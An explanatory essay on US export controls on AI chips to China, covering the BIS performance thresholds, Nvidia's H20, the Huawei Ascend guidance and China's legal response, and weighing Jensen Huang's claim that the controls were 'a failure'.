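# Jensen Huang's claim that US chip export controls on China were "a failure"

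## What the United States restricts, and how the rules stood in May 2025

On 21 May 2025, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, said that US export controls on AI chips to China had been "a failure". Export controls forbid sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without government permission. The controls on AI chips date from October 2022 and stopped Nvidia from selling its leading processors in China. Huang had long opposed them. Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that they would encourage Chinese substitutes and shut American companies out of the market.

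Whether the export controls failed depends on what the officials who wrote them wanted to achieve. To judge Huang's claim, it also helps to know what the rules restricted by the spring of 2025.

### Why computing power matters

Nvidia designs chips and has other firms, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. Its main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, which requires doing the same simple calculation for millions of dots on a screen at once. AI involves similar work. An AI model consists mostly of a huge collection of numbers, called weights, and running the model means repeatedly multiplying incoming data by those weights and adding up the results. Training the model means doing this across enormous amounts of text or images and adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the answers. An ordinary processor could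 do this work too, but far too slowly.

A developer with more chips can train a bigger model on more data, run more experiments and serve more users. The largest models need thousands of chips working together, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Demand for this hardware has made Nvidia very large. In the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, its revenue was $44.1 billion, 69% more than a year earlier (Nvidia, 2025).

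### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They include the Commerce Control List, which assigns a code to each kind of controlled item. The code for advanced computing chips is 3A090. Each entry specifies the technical features that make an item subject to control and the destinations covered.

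A company that wants to ship a listed item to a covered destination has to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, so a licence requirement is not by itself a ban. But it comes close to one when BIS announces in advance that it will normally refuse. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a "presumption of denial" for most applications to send advanced chips to China, which means that BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant can overcome the presumption.

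The Entity List restricts sales by customer instead of by product. It names companies, laboratories and other organisations, and a seller may need a licence to supply them with goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one. In October 2022 BIS tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. It had added four of them in 2015 because it linked them to supercomputers that it suspected were used in work on nuclear explosives.

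US export controls can apply even to a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and ships directly to China. Under a set of "foreign direct product" rules, BIS claims authority over certain foreign-made goods when their makers rely on specified American technology or software. Advanced chip production depends heavily on both, so the controls apply far beyond the United States.

### The rule of October 2022

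The controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022, under President Joe Biden. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced restrictions on both the chips and the means of making them. For chips, BIS created the 3A090 entry and required licences for items going into Chinese supercomputers. It also restricted equipment, and help from American citizens and companies, for Chinese factories capable of making advanced chips. For processors, this covered factories using three-dimensional transistors and a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer. Separate thresholds applied to memory chips.

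The first version of 3A090 controlled a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also reached a score of 4,800 on a measure of calculating speed. A chip with slower links was not covered, however fast it calculated. Nvidia accordingly made the A800 and the H800, versions of its two best data-centre chips with slower links, for the Chinese market.

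A year later BIS had concluded that some of the chips outside its test offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it, and in October 2023 it issued a new rule to cover them. Nvidia (2023) told investors in a filing that the rule applied to products including the A100 and H100, the A800 and H800 derived from them, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China to a group of countries that included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because it worried about chips reaching China through third parties.

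### The formula

The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the test of link speed and relied on two other numbers. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of "multiply-accumulate" steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. It is therefore equivalent to multiplying the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits.

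The score multiplies a chip's speed by bit length to make different number formats comparable. A chip can typically perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit ones. With the multiplication, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip's score differs between formats, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip over zeros.

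The second number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (Only the area of logic circuits with modern three-dimensional transistors counts.) BIS added it to stop buyers from getting round a limit on each chip by ordering a larger number of small, efficient chips that together would equal a forbidden one. For chips intended for data centres, the two numbers combine like this:

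| TPP | Performance density | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed (3A090.a) |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence needed (3A090.a) |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Controlled, with a notification route (3A090.b) |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Controlled, with a notification route (3A090.b) |
| Any lower combination | | Outside 3A090 |

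Under the notification route, a seller could tell BIS about a planned shipment to China and proceed if BIS did not object within 25 days, provided the buyer was not military. Chips outside 3A090 needed neither a license nor notification under that rule, and Nvidia aimed to make chips that fell outside it.

### The H20, a chip built to the limit

Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many of the leading AI models of 2023 and 2024, runs at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 limit. Nvidia produced the H20 for China. It used the same Hopper architecture, adapted to the American limits, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025). The H20 runs at about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368, just below the nearest threshold of 2,400.

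Even with a TPP under 2,400, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also had to keep its density below 3.2. For a TPP of 2,368, that requires more than 740 square millimetres of silicon, which is a very big chip. Designers normally want more performance from that much area, but the low density made this product legal.

Nvidia kept the H20's memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its own memory) slightly above the H100's. The TPP formula does not include memory bandwidth, which matters more for using a finished model than for training one.

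A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 70 billion bytes. To produce the next word for a single user, the chip has to fetch all of those bytes and do roughly 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. An H20 can do that arithmetic in about half a millisecond, but fetching the weights takes over 17 milliseconds because its memory supplies 4 trillion bytes a second. Its arithmetic circuits sit idle nearly all the time, so the H100's nearly sevenfold advantage in arithmetic speed would make almost no difference.

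That is the extreme case. A commercial service groups many users' requests together and fetches the weights once for the whole group, so arithmetic speed matters more, and it matters more still in training. But the H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP. Chinese companies had at first shown little interest in Nvidia's export versions. By early 2025, heise online noted, they were reportedly ordering more H20s to run models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though they may also have ordered more because they expected a ban.

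### January to May 2025

Three decisions in the first five months of 2025 changed the rules that Huang was talking about, and it is easy to muddle them.

The first concerned the rest of the world more than China. In January, in the Biden administration's last week, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) described as "significant and complex new export controls". According to the research firm Kharon, the rule would have sorted the world's countries into three tiers, with a licensing system for advanced chips across all of them and for certain AI models. O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025) highlighted the caps it would have placed on how many chips could go to many countries. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

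On 9 April the new administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, according to a securities filing by the company (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The TPP formula counts neither kind of bandwidth. The H20 still passed the thresholds in 3A090, which had not changed, but the licence requirement applied anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the new controls also covered AMD's rival MI308 and its equivalents. On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement cost the company billions of dollars.

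The official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a use that BIS had restricted since 2022. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, argued that the Chinese internet company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach of existing controls". This is an allegation by advocates of a ban, not a finding by BIS. It still illustrates a weakness in judging chips one at a time, because enough permitted chips wired together make a machine that the rules forbid.

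On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the administration dropped it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have burdened American companies, stifled innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to a second tier. BIS called this a rescission, but legally it was an instruction to officers not to enforce the rule until it was formally repealed and replaced. The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump* reported that two weeks later Nvidia was still warning investors that no replacement had appeared and that one might bring new restrictions. Most of the rule was not formally repealed until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule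 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

None of this loosened the restrictions on China. AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* pointed out that the United States had already restricted exports to adversaries such as China and Russia before the Diffusion Rule. In the same announcement, BIS published new guidance against Chinese access to AI technology, including a warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. When Huang called the controls a failure in Taipei eight days later, Washington had just made them stricter. The 2023 thresholds and the limits on chipmaking equipment were in force, and the H20 needed a licence.

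### What the controls were supposed to achieve

The officials behind the controls described their purpose in several ways, and the descriptions do not all set the same test.

In the legal documents, US officials stressed military power and repression. BIS wrote in the 2022 rule that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and monitor its own citizens. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said in the accompanying announcement that his "north star" was to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, made the same case for the 2023 update, describing the controls in Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023) as protecting technologies with "clear national security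 or human rights implications".

BIS also restricted sales to ordinary Chinese internet companies because, it said, it could not reliably tell civilian from military uses. Under a strategy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government works to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, and BIS argued that this makes it hard to know where a given item will end up. By 2023 BIS was also worried, more specifically, that the most advanced AI models could improve weapons design, battlefield planning and cyber attacks, whoever had trained them. From then on, slowing Chinese work on frontier AI was part of the military aim, at least for large general-purpose models.

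The White House set out a broader aim three weeks before the first rule. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told a technology summit that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said this was no longer enough, and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

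This goal is demanding and hard to test. Judging whether the policy met it requires comparing the actual American lead with the lead that would have existed without the controls, which nobody can observe directly. Sullivan did not promise that China would stop advancing, so the good chips and models that Chinese companies have produced do not by themselves show that the policy failed. An American lead does not show that it worked either, since the United States was ahead before the controls began. The military aim is also hard to check, because the relevant facts about Chinese weapons programmes are mostly secret.

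Two further aims bear more directly on Huang's complaint. The first was to hold back China's chip production as well as its chip purchases. BIS wrote in the 2022 rule that an ability to make such chips "indigenously within China" would itself be contrary to American security interests. If the controls led China to build a strong chip industry sooner than it otherwise would have, they would have defeated one of their stated purposes.

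BIS also wanted to preserve American commercial strength. In the 2023 rule it wrote that it had sought not to undercut US technology leadership, and it cited the 2018 statute, under which national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science, engineering and manufacturing. The Trump administration kept both aims in May 2025. Jeffery Kessler, the new head of BIS, promised to share American AI technology with trusted countries "while keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries".

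BIS had also heard an early version of Huang's objection. In a public comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap American companies left. The 2023 rule widened the controls, but in it BIS replied that it shared concerns about acting alone and putting American companies at a disadvantage, and that it meant to keep the controls as focused as possible.

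## The US warning against Huawei's Ascend chips and China's response

In 2025 the Ascend AI chips made by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei were the non-American product most likely to fill the gap Nvidia left in China. The United States has sanctioned Huawei since 2019, as Lim noted in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips* (2025), but companies such as Nvidia increasingly saw Ascend as a true competitor. Ordinary export controls do little against such chips. BIS can stop an American company from shipping processors to Shanghai, but Huawei designs Ascend in China and sells it mainly to Chinese customers.

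On 13 May 2025 BIS tried another approach, applying an existing rule to Chinese AI chips. The rule, General Prohibition 10 (GP10) of the EAR, bars people from dealing in an item when they know that it is tied to an export violation. Under the three-page *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), a company in Brazil or Malaysia could break American export law by running a Huawei server that had never entered the United States.

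### The argument in the guidance

The guidance covers chips that meet the limits in 3A090 and come from companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or from companies whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS reasoned like this:

1. The chip is probably subject to the EAR. Its designer probably used American software or technology, or its factory used equipment derived from American technology, or both. Under the foreign direct product rules, either is enough.
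2. Someone therefore probably needed a licence at two points in production: when the designer sent the design files to the factory, and when the factory sent the chips back.
3. Unless BIS granted those licences, the designer or the factory probably violated the EAR.
4. GP10 therefore applies to anyone who uses the chip while knowing this.

BIS gave a separate reason for thinking a licence was necessary. Some companies' entries on the Entity List have a footnote that extends American jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods whenever the company takes part in the deal. If such a company ordered, bought or made the chip, the chip could need a licence.

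The second step also covers transfers within China, because the EAR apply to "in-country" transfers as well as exports. A Chinese company can therefore need permission from Washington to send a design file to another Chinese company in China. Most of the violations BIS had in mind would have taken place entirely inside the country.

The third step is odd because BIS issues the licences, so it presumably knows whether it ever granted one for an Ascend chip, but it did not tell readers. It wrote that a violation was likely "unless such authorization was obtained", and advised companies to ask their suppliers. It did not accuse a particular factory of a particular offence or publish evidence of one. The case against the chips is an inference from how the industry generally makes advanced chips, though a strong one given the industry's dependence on American technology.

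BIS wrote that there was a "high probability" that production had required a licence. Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explained the legal purpose of this phrase in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025). Under the EAR, a person "knows" of a violation if they are certain of it or aware of a high probability that it exists. By announcing that Ascend chips probably involved a violation, BIS gave everyone who read the announcement the knowledge that GP10 requires. After 13 May, it was much harder for a buyer to claim plausibly that it had no idea how Huawei made its chips. The law firm Freshfields read the standard as covering even companies that only had "reason to know" of a violation.

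BIS said it would presume that GP10 applies to three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D (misspelt "Ascent" in the document). It called the list illustrative and said it would update it as needed, so the guidance can also cover Chinese chips that aren't listed. The law firm Crowell & Moring interpreted the presumption as covering activity by both American and foreign companies.

Companies can in principle overcome the presumption. BIS told them that, before doing anything with such a chip, they should confirm with their supplier that BIS had authorised both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the transfer of the chip back from it. Lichtenbaum interprets this to mean that a company that cannot show both authorisations may be liable. A supplier without those licences cannot produce them, so for most buyers the advice amounts to avoiding the chips.

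The possible penalties include prison, fines and loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges can be worse for a manufacturer than a fine, because it can cut the whole company off from American components and software. BIS made one exception, promising not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip such as the 910C solely to analyse its technical capabilities, for example through destructive testing. The exception does not cover using the chip to run a chatbot.

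### From exports to use

GP10 can reach this far because it covers financing, buying, storing, transporting, servicing and using an item, as well as selling and exporting it. The original violation has to involve an export or a transfer, but a person who violates GP10 need not have exported anything.

According to Lichtenbaum, BIS for most of GP10's history applied the rule narrowly, to companies that discovered and reported their own illegal shipments. Such a company could not keep servicing or otherwise dealing with the item until BIS's enforcement office gave it a waiver.

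That changed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. BIS began publishing a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia or Belarus in apparent violation of new American rules, and warned that anyone who serviced them might be breaking the law. The list eventually included hundreds of aircraft. Because BIS had put the whole industry on notice, it did not have to show that a mechanic in a third country had known about a given flight. It wanted to ground the aircraft by making sure nobody would refuel or repair them.

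Lichtenbaum thinks the Ascend guidance follows the same logic, and it does use public notice in the same way, but the evidence is different. Each aircraft on the list was an identifiable machine that had made an identifiable flight. With Ascend, BIS named whole product lines, and a buyer has no comparable record to check. The chip warning is therefore easier to dispute in principle, although a company would have to risk a case to do so.

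Lichtenbaum reported that BIS officials went further in meetings with industry groups than they had in print, saying that most activities connected with these chips would raise a GP10 issue. In their view, GP10 would apply to an American company that sells a cooling fan to a firm that will build it into an Ascend server. They also counted updates to software that supports the chip as "servicing" it. Lichtenbaum called the legal basis for this unclear. His objection seems right, because the tainted item is the chip, and someone who sells a fan is not obviously using or servicing a chip. He asked BIS to put its interpretation and its legal reasons in an official document.

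### The change to the press release

The press release announcing the guidance, not the guidance itself, caused the argument over the words "anywhere in the world". On 13 May BIS said in the release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. News reports led with the phrase, including Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025), which attributed it to the guidance.

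Within days, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the phrase. The revised release, still dated 13 May, describes the guidance as "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) pointed out that BIS kept the guidance in place.

BIS overstated its case in the first release. In the guidance, BIS wrote that using the chips "risks violating" the controls, and its argument depends on the absence of a licence, but in the release it called every use illegal. The edit brought the release into line with the guidance and did not change anyone's legal position. That includes foreign companies, since BIS had addressed the guidance to people and companies "in the United States and abroad".

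### China's replies

China objected immediately, and its objections grew more specific over about a week.

By 16 May China had urged BIS to withdraw the guidance and called it "unilateral bullying", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). Chinese officials also complained privately to American officials. The timing was awkward for both governments. At talks in Geneva earlier that month, Lim reported, the United States had agreed to cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China had cut its tariffs on American goods to 10%.

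On 19 May a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said that BIS had adjusted the wording of its press release, but that the guidance itself was still discriminatory and still distorted the market, according to *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025) by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. MOFCOM said that the guidance seriously violated the consensus reached in Geneva. It also objected that Washington was trying to interfere with how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China, which is what the guidance would do if anyone applied it there.

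MOFCOM added that such tactics would eventually weaken the American technology industry, citing the proverb "Tripping others up won't make you run faster." The ministry had an obvious interest in saying so, but Jensen Huang had been making a similar prediction for his own reasons, and he repeated it in Taipei two days later.

On 20 May the foreign minister, Wang Yi, accused the United States of trying to ban Chinese chips comprehensively. On 21 May, the day of Huang's remark, MOFCOM warned that any organisation or individual that implemented the American measures, or helped to implement them, might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and would bear legal responsibility. According to CGTN (2025), the ministry also claimed that the United States was depriving other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and AI. Crouse noted in *China Accuses US of ‘Typical Acts of Unilateral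 Bullying’* (2025) that the ministry did not specify what it would do to a company that complied with the American measures.

On 21 May, MOFCOM classed the guidance among "discriminatory restrictive measures", giving legal significance to a word that had sounded like ordinary diplomatic complaint two days earlier. Article 12 of the 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law prohibits anyone from implementing such measures when a foreign state takes them against Chinese citizens or organisations, so the classification gave Chinese companies a possible ground for suing.

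According to Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*, a Chinese company harmed by a violation of Article 12 can ask a Chinese court to stop the conduct and award damages. Under regulations the Chinese government issued in March 2025, officials can also summon the offender for an interview and order it to correct its behaviour. Neither the law nor the regulations define what it means to "implement or assist in implementing" a foreign measure, so officials and judges have wide discretion.

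### A company offered Ascend servers

A hypothetical German machinery maker is in a common position, with a factory in Suzhou and many customers in the United States. It wants to run an AI model at the factory to inspect parts for defects. A Chinese supplier offers it 20 servers, each with eight Ascend 910C chips, at a good price.

If the company accepts, it will buy and use 160 chips, and GP10 covers both acts. Its lawyers have read the guidance, so it cannot easily claim ignorance. The servers would stay in Suzhou, but the penalty could affect the company everywhere, including factories in Germany that rely on American parts. Renting the same machines from a Chinese cloud provider might not help, because GP10 lists using a chip separately from buying one.

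If the company instead declines and writes to the supplier that American export law leaves it no choice, the supplier has a signed letter showing that the company implemented a foreign measure against a Chinese product. The supplier could take that letter to court under Article 12.

The company could also follow BIS's advice and ask the supplier for proof of the two licences. But Geopolitechs raised the possibility that even checking for compliance with the guidance would count as helping to implement it. A contract clause requiring suppliers to follow the guidance would carry a similar risk.

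A company could choose other hardware over Huawei's Ascend chips, perhaps because its engineers already write software for Nvidia's chips and don't want to start again. A genuine commercial reason ought to satisfy both governments. But Geopolitechs asked how anyone would tell such a reason from a pretext, and I doubt that anyone reliably could.

This gives every company that refuses Ascend chips a motive to record a commercial reason, whatever its real reason. It also makes the effect of the guidance very hard to measure, because companies that obeyed it have good reason not to say so.

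The European Union also has a law against complying with certain foreign sanctions, but companies can apply for a waiver. Geopolitechs noted that the Chinese law offers no waiver. A company could tell an American court that Chinese law had compelled it to use the chips, a defence called foreign sovereign compulsion. A US appeals court deferred to the Chinese government in a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C producers. But American courts have since become less receptive to this defence, and the US government would almost certainly argue that national security overrides it.

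The only publicly known case under Article 12 at the time offered companies limited reassurance. A Chinese firm had built an oil storage and water treatment module for a European client. After the work was finished, the US Treasury put the Chinese firm on a sanctions list, and the client refused to pay the nearly 100 million yuan it owed. The Chinese firm sued in China, and the client eventually got a Treasury licence and paid. The licence resolved the conflict, but BIS seems unlikely to grant similar permission for Ascend. However, a supplier that had only lost a sale, rather than gone unpaid for completed work, would probably find its damages harder to prove.

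### Enforcement up to late 2026

BIS does not appear to have brought a public case under the guidance, so any effect so far has probably come from the threat of enforcement. Lichtenbaum mentioned no cases in August 2025, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists only the guidance's adoption on 13 May 2025. This is weak evidence about what BIS may do later, since export cases often become public years after the conduct.

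The guidance still seems to be in effect. *Why “Using” Huawei Ascend 910B Can Violate U.S. Export Rules* (Hamamoto, 2026), an article by a compliance software vendor updated in October, stated that BIS had not rescinded it. BIS issued a new chip rule the following month, but its summary of that rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not withdraw the GP10 guidance. BIS also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, according to Morrison Foerster. The first step of the argument against Ascend depends on that rule.

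China has since begun issuing formal orders of the kind it only hinted at in May 2025, though not about chips. On 2 May 2026, MOFCOM prohibited people and companies in China, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign firms, from complying with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of trading with Iran. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes this as the first such order under rules China adopted in 2021. Also in 2026, MOFCOM announced an order against carrying out certain EU investigative measures aimed at the Chinese company Nuctech. The German machinery maker would have more reason to take a Chinese warning seriously now than in 2025.

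Malaysia was an early test of the guidance outside China. On 19 May 2025, deputy minister Teo Nie Ching said that Ascend chips would power a new national AI programme. TrendForce (2025) relayed reports that a local firm, Skyvast Cloud, was using servers with eight Ascend chips each, and that Skyvast and a Chinese partner planned to deploy 3,000 high-performance processors by 2026. Teo's office soon retracted her remarks about Huawei. Huawei told Lim that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none.

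The timing alone can't establish that the guidance caused the retraction. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, cited the reports as a justification for dropping the Diffusion Rule and its limits on American chip exports.

A year later, Huawei was preparing a larger push abroad. Tom's Hardware's *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* reported in July 2026 that the company planned to sell its Ascend 950 series in South Korea from the fourth quarter and had signed distribution agreements with two local firms, Hansol PNS and SK Shieldus. The 950 is not among the three chips BIS named, but it may well be covered anyway, since Huawei claims one version has nearly three times the inference performance of the H20, which was itself only just below the American limits. Korean industry observers expected resistance over security, power consumption and dependence on Huawei's software.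 Tom's Hardware did not list American export law among the obstacles.

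## What Huang said in Taipei and the argument he made

Huang made his remark while China and the United States were arguing over the Ascend warning, and several news articles covered both. Vaid (2025), in *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'*, reported the remark for the German broadcaster DW and ended with China's protest. Nobody mentions the Ascend warning in the long but partial, lightly edited transcript of the session in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025), although a reader of the combined coverage could easily conclude that Huang was joining the dispute.

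### The questions he was answering

Huang brought up export controls while taking questions from journalists after his keynote speech at Computex. Someone had asked about NVLink Fusion, a product that lets other companies' chips connect to Nvidia's. Huang explained it, said he would happily work with the chip company Broadcom, and then began talking about the H20 chips that Nvidia could no longer sell. He guessed that the Chinese market would be worth $50 billion the following year.

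After the two exchanged a few words in Mandarin, Huang repeated a question in English, which was whether he was upset at the policy. He said he wasn't upset but thought the policy was wrong, and he listed his reasons. He ended by saying, "all in all, the export control was a failure, the facts would suggest it."

Huang criticised the AI Diffusion Rule later, in reply to other reporters. When Max Cherney of Reuters asked how Nvidia would keep growing, Huang said the rule had aimed to limit the spread of American AI and that President Trump had realised this was "exactly the wrong goal". A Wall Street Journal reporter then asked whether the new approach would last. Huang replied that events had shown the rule's assumptions to be "fundamentally flawed", because the United States was not the only provider of AI.

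*Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025), a Reuters story that Cherney co-wrote and BNN Bloomberg published, quotes "a failure" and "fundamentally flawed" in the same sentence and says Huang was talking about the Diffusion Rule. Others understood "a failure" differently. Axios took it to be about the curbs that began in 2022, and Quartz took it as a verdict on years of Biden-era restrictions. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) also connected it with sales to China.

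Huang was calling the controls on China a failure, rather than the Diffusion Rule. As evidence, he cited a loss of market share in China over four years, which the Diffusion Rule cannot have caused because companies never had to comply with it. The White House also seems to have understood him to mean the China controls. Axios reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, responded the same day that officials heard Nvidia's concerns but did not plan to loosen the restrictions on China.

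Huang's phrase "the export control" is loose, because he was condemning a policy that two presidents had built up. He measured the damage from the start of the Biden administration, but the H20 write-off he complained about followed a decision by the Trump administration a month earlier.

Huang saw the two criticisms as connected. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), published two days before the remark, the interviewer suggested that the end of the Diffusion Rule had got Huang halfway to what he wanted. Huang said it was about 10% and that the other 90% was China.

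### The argument in five premises

Huang gave his reasons in pieces, across several answers. Put together, they make an argument like this:

1. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from nearly 95% to 50%, and Chinese technology took the rest.
2. Chinese AI researchers carried on with their work, using second-best chips when they could not get enough of Nvidia's.
3. The controls gave Chinese chip companies the energy and government support to develop faster.
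4. Power is cheap in China and land is plentiful, so Chinese companies can use more chips in place of better ones.
5. Half of the world's AI researchers are in China, so it matters whose platform they build on.

Therefore, the export control was a failure.

Huang made the point about cheap power in a later answer about Chinese start-ups, where he used it to support a narrower conclusion, that the H20 ban was "not effective". Including it makes his case stronger than it was in the answer where he used the word "failure".

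The lost market share counts against the controls only if they caused it. Huang measures the fall from the start of Biden's term in January 2021, 21 months before the first controls, so part of it may have come earlier. Beijing was also encouraging Chinese data centres to buy local chips. A company's sales can also rise while its share falls, as when it goes from 95% of a market to 50% of one three times the size. Huang partly anticipated this objection by pointing out that Nvidia had to sell weaker chips in China at lower average prices.

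Few people would dispute that Chinese researchers kept working, but Huang also said that "nothing changed". That is true only if they would have made no more progress with all the Nvidia chips they wanted. He offered no evidence for this, and his description of the alternatives as second best suggests that something did change. DeepSeek is a poor example for his argument because, as he had just said, the Chinese company built its model on Nvidia hardware. Its success shows how good Chinese researchers are, but not that they can do without American chips.

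The claim about Chinese chip companies also depends on a comparison, since they might have developed just as fast without the controls. In the Stratechery interview, Huang said there was "no question we spur them", but he added that he had fully expected China to keep up anyway, which weakens the case for blaming the controls.

Huang also talked about the controls as if they covered only chip sales, but since 2022 they have also restricted the equipment China needs to make advanced chips. The chip restrictions give Huawei customers, while the equipment restrictions make it harder to supply them. Huang's premise holds only if the first effect is larger. The Stratechery interviewer argued that Washington had its priorities backwards because it limited chip sales while letting China buy too much chipmaking equipment. Huang replied by talking about how few people Nvidia employed in Washington.

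### More chips instead of better ones

AI developers can make up for slower chips by using more of them, because they can split much of the arithmetic among many processors. If one Chinese chip does a third as much work as an American one, a laboratory that would have bought 10,000 American chips can buy 30,000 Chinese ones. They will use more electricity, but this may not matter much if electricity is cheap.

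The laboratory still has to find 30,000 chips. If Chinese factories can supply only 10,000, it gets a third of the computing power, no matter how cheap its electricity is. The chips also need fast links and enough memory to work well together. Cheap power removes one constraint, so Huang's argument works only if power was the constraint that mattered.

Huang's argument works better for the April 2025 ban on the H20 than for the controls as a whole. Replacing a weakened H20 takes far fewer Chinese chips than replacing an H100, so the H20 ban could have been ineffective even if the older ban on Nvidia's best chips worked well.

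In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel told Huang that Huawei's 910C had between a third and a half of the performance of Nvidia's H200, and cited estimates that China could produce only a tenth of the computing power that the United States had. Huang answered that Chinese companies used twice as many chips, and that Huawei had shipped "millions". He also said that energy and chips could each make up for a shortage of the other. But electricity cannot make up for having no chips, so the dispute depends on how many China can produce.

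### Why the platform matters

Huang's point about researchers is about software. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, ties developers to its chips. Huang told Stratechery that when more people own a platform's chips, more developers write for them, which makes the chips more useful, increases sales and brings in more developers. If half of the world's AI researchers have to build on Huawei's chips instead, Huawei benefits from this cycle.

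In Taipei Huang said that 50% of the world's AI researchers were in China, but two days earlier he had said that 50% were Chinese. In that earlier interview he also mentioned the many researchers from China at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Someone who grew up in Wuhan and works in San Francisco counts only towards the share who are Chinese, and an American ban on sales to China does not push that person towards Huawei. The platform argument therefore depends on how many researchers work in China.

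Huang's argument also depends on it being hard to switch chips. Patel objected that Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that Tesla's and Apple's sales in China had not stopped Chinese rivals from overtaking them there. Huang said that changing chips takes a lot of work, unlike changing car brands, which a buyer can do overnight. He pointed to x86 and Arm, two processor designs whose users have stayed with them for decades.

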